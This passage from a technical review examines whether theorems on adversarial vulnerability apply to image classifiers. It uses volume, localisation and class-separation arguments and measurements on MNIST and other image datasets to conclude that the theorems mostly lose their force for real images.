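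They scale all images to fit inside a ball of radius 1. If a classifier errs on at most a share δ of images under ℓ2 attacks of size ε, then at least one class is localised at rate ε. The proof looks at the region A to which the classifier gives a certain label. The images that are safe from attack lie more than ε inside A, and the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a basic result about the volumes of thickened sets, limits how much of A is that deep:

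$$\mathrm{vol}(A_{\text{deep}})\le(1-\varepsilon)^d\,\mathrm{vol}(A)\le e^{-\varepsilon d}\,\mathrm{vol}(A)$$

With ε = 0.1 and 784 dimensions, the deep part has less than 10⁻³⁵ of the region's volume.

The theorem assumes that no image lies within ε of the ball's surface. Any data that satisfy this assumption are localised at rate ε, up to the constant C, whether or not a robust classifier exists, because a ball of radius 1 − ε has (1 − ε)^d of the unit ball's volume. Digits in the pixel cube violate the assumption, because their blank pixels place them on the cube's walls.

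A similar conclusion holds in the cube. Suppose a classifier gives a label to at most half the cube. By Shafahi and colleagues' inequality, the images with that label that withstand perturbations with an MSE of γ fill a volume of at most about e^(−πγd). A class can therefore be robust at that MSE only if it is localised at a rate of about πγ or more.

Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues prove that adding separation is enough. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ′ of its images lie within 2ε of another class's set. Then some classifier errs on at most a share δ + γ′ of images under attack. It labels everything within ε of S_k as k, except where these zones overlap. The distance has to be 2ε because the attacker can move an image by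 ε, and the result must still be more than ε from every other class's set. The classifier's robustness comes from separation, since the proof never uses the volume of the sets.

Their example on a high-dimensional sphere shows how this can make the earlier theorems inapplicable. One class lies within 0.1 of a point P, with its images' distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class's density grows without bound near P, so Shafahi and colleagues' sphere theorem gives no guarantee. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes, and an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can push only the outer tenth of the first class across it. Nearly all of the second class is much farther from the boundary.

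The best evidence that MNIST classes are separated comes from the certified networks. A network certified on 98.5% of test digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 separates the zones around those digits by class, even though the digits were not in its training set.

### How small a volume do images occupy?

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation on their three sets of larger images. For each class, they found the principal components and drew the smallest box along those directions that contained every image. The shrinkage rate is

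$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln \mathrm{vol(box)}}{d}$$

A rate of 0.80 means the box has a typical width of e^(−0.80), or 0.45, in each direction, and a rate of 2.91 means a typical width of 0.05. The table gives the average rate over classes, followed by the rate for the whole dataset.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 / 0.43 | 1.34 / 0.90 | 1.82 / 1.35 | 2.91 / 2.31 |
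| Food-30 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 1.17 / 0.96 | 1.53 / 1.26 | 2.27 / 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 / 1.17 | 1.66 / 1.53 | 2.02 / 1.87 | 2.70 / 2.46 |

The classes are localised at every image size, and the localisation rate rises with resolution. But most of this localisation is common to the whole dataset. Images in general occupy little of pixel space, probably because neighbouring pixels are so alike, and each class occupies only a somewhat smaller region. The rates are therefore of little use for judging how well the classes are separated.

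The rise with resolution is partly an artefact. A 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 values, and the box has zero volume unless a class has more images than that. VegSeed has 300 photographs per class, so the researchers made 100 altered versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them. With barely more samples than dimensions, the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. Even for 30,000 independent samples from a bell curve, this would inflate λ by about 0.4 at 96 pixels, compared with 0.03 at 32. Altered copies of the same photographs are far from independent, so the real inflation may be larger. However, a box around every image overstates the volume a class fills. The researchers describe the added images as a numerical device and do not treat them as a faithful sample of the class.

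A class inside such a box has a density of at least e^(λd) somewhere. Putting that into the cube theorem gives a guaranteed success rate for the attacker of

$$1-\frac{e^{-d(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma}}$$

at best, where γ is the MSE. If γ is below about λ/π, the exponent is positive and the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For λ = 0.80, that threshold is an MSE of 0.25, or a change of about 0.5 per pixel, which is enough to turn any image grey. The attacks in the study needed an MSE of less than 0.001.

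The team did not measure MNIST, but a simple calculation places digits below the threshold. More than 60 of the 784 pixels are blank in every training digit, so a box around the digits has no volume. Even if each blank pixel had a width of one grey level, 1/255, and every other pixel had its full range, 60 blank pixels would give a λ of 0.42. The theorem then guarantees nothing for changes below about 0.37 per pixel. Copying pixels keeps the same proportion blank, so the enlarged digits of b-MNIST also fall below the threshold.

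### Which theorems lose their force

The cube theorem gives no useful guarantee for digits, and the theorem on concentrated distributions makes hardly any errors unavoidable at ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.4. The sphere results and Dube's theorem do not apply to digits. Dai and Gifford's theorem holds for every digit classifier, but it is mostly about images of random noise, so it does not limit accuracy on digits.

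The assumption behind Fawzi and colleagues' theorem on smooth generators is more plausible for MNIST, because a smooth generator could describe digits well. But the theorem's guarantee weakens as the generator takes fewer random numbers as input, and MNIST's estimated intrinsic dimension is only about 13 to 38. With the same scaling as before, the theorem guarantees that most digits are within about half a digit's norm of another label for 15 random numbers, and within about a third for 38. These ℓ2 distances are roughly 3 to 5, well above the 1 to 2 that fools ordinary networks.

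### Why an escape from the theorems does not supply a classifier

The concentration estimates rely on hypothetical classifiers that are correct everywhere outside a chosen region. Constructing one would require already knowing the true label of every image. Pal and colleagues' general construction also requires knowing the sets S_k, but a training set contains only scattered points from them. They note that their result is compatible with theorems showing that a robust classifier can exist but require too much computation to find.

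Learning a robust classifier may also take too many examples. Bhagoji and colleagues analyse a model in which each class is a Gaussian distribution whose mean the learner has to estimate. Their exact formula sharpens earlier bounds for a low-noise version of this model, which put the number of training examples needed for robustness between β²d/log d and β²d, up to constant factors, where d is the number of pixels and β is the ℓ∞ budget. Quadrupling the number of pixels would then require almost four times as many examples. The model gives every pixel independent noise, so it may describe high-resolution scans to some extent, but not images enlarged by copying pixels.

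Pal and colleagues built a classifier for the special case where each class lies close to a flat, low-dimensional subspace. It reconstructs an image as a weighted sum of training images, then chooses the label by a vote over the training images used in the sum. The label provably stays the same within a many-sided region around the image, which can extend much farther in some directions than in others.

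Pal and colleagues tested their classifier on MNIST digits scaled to a norm of 1 and compared it with randomised smoothing, which certifies a ball around each image. Smoothing certified fewer than 10% of digits beyond a budget of 0.06, equivalent to about 0.6 for a typical unscaled digit. Attacks confined to the many-sided regions pushed smoothing's actual accuracy below 10% at a budget of about 0.4. The new classifier withstands those attacks by construction, so the comparison shows that the two guarantees cover different perturbations, but not which classifier is more robust overall. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not lie near flat subspaces.
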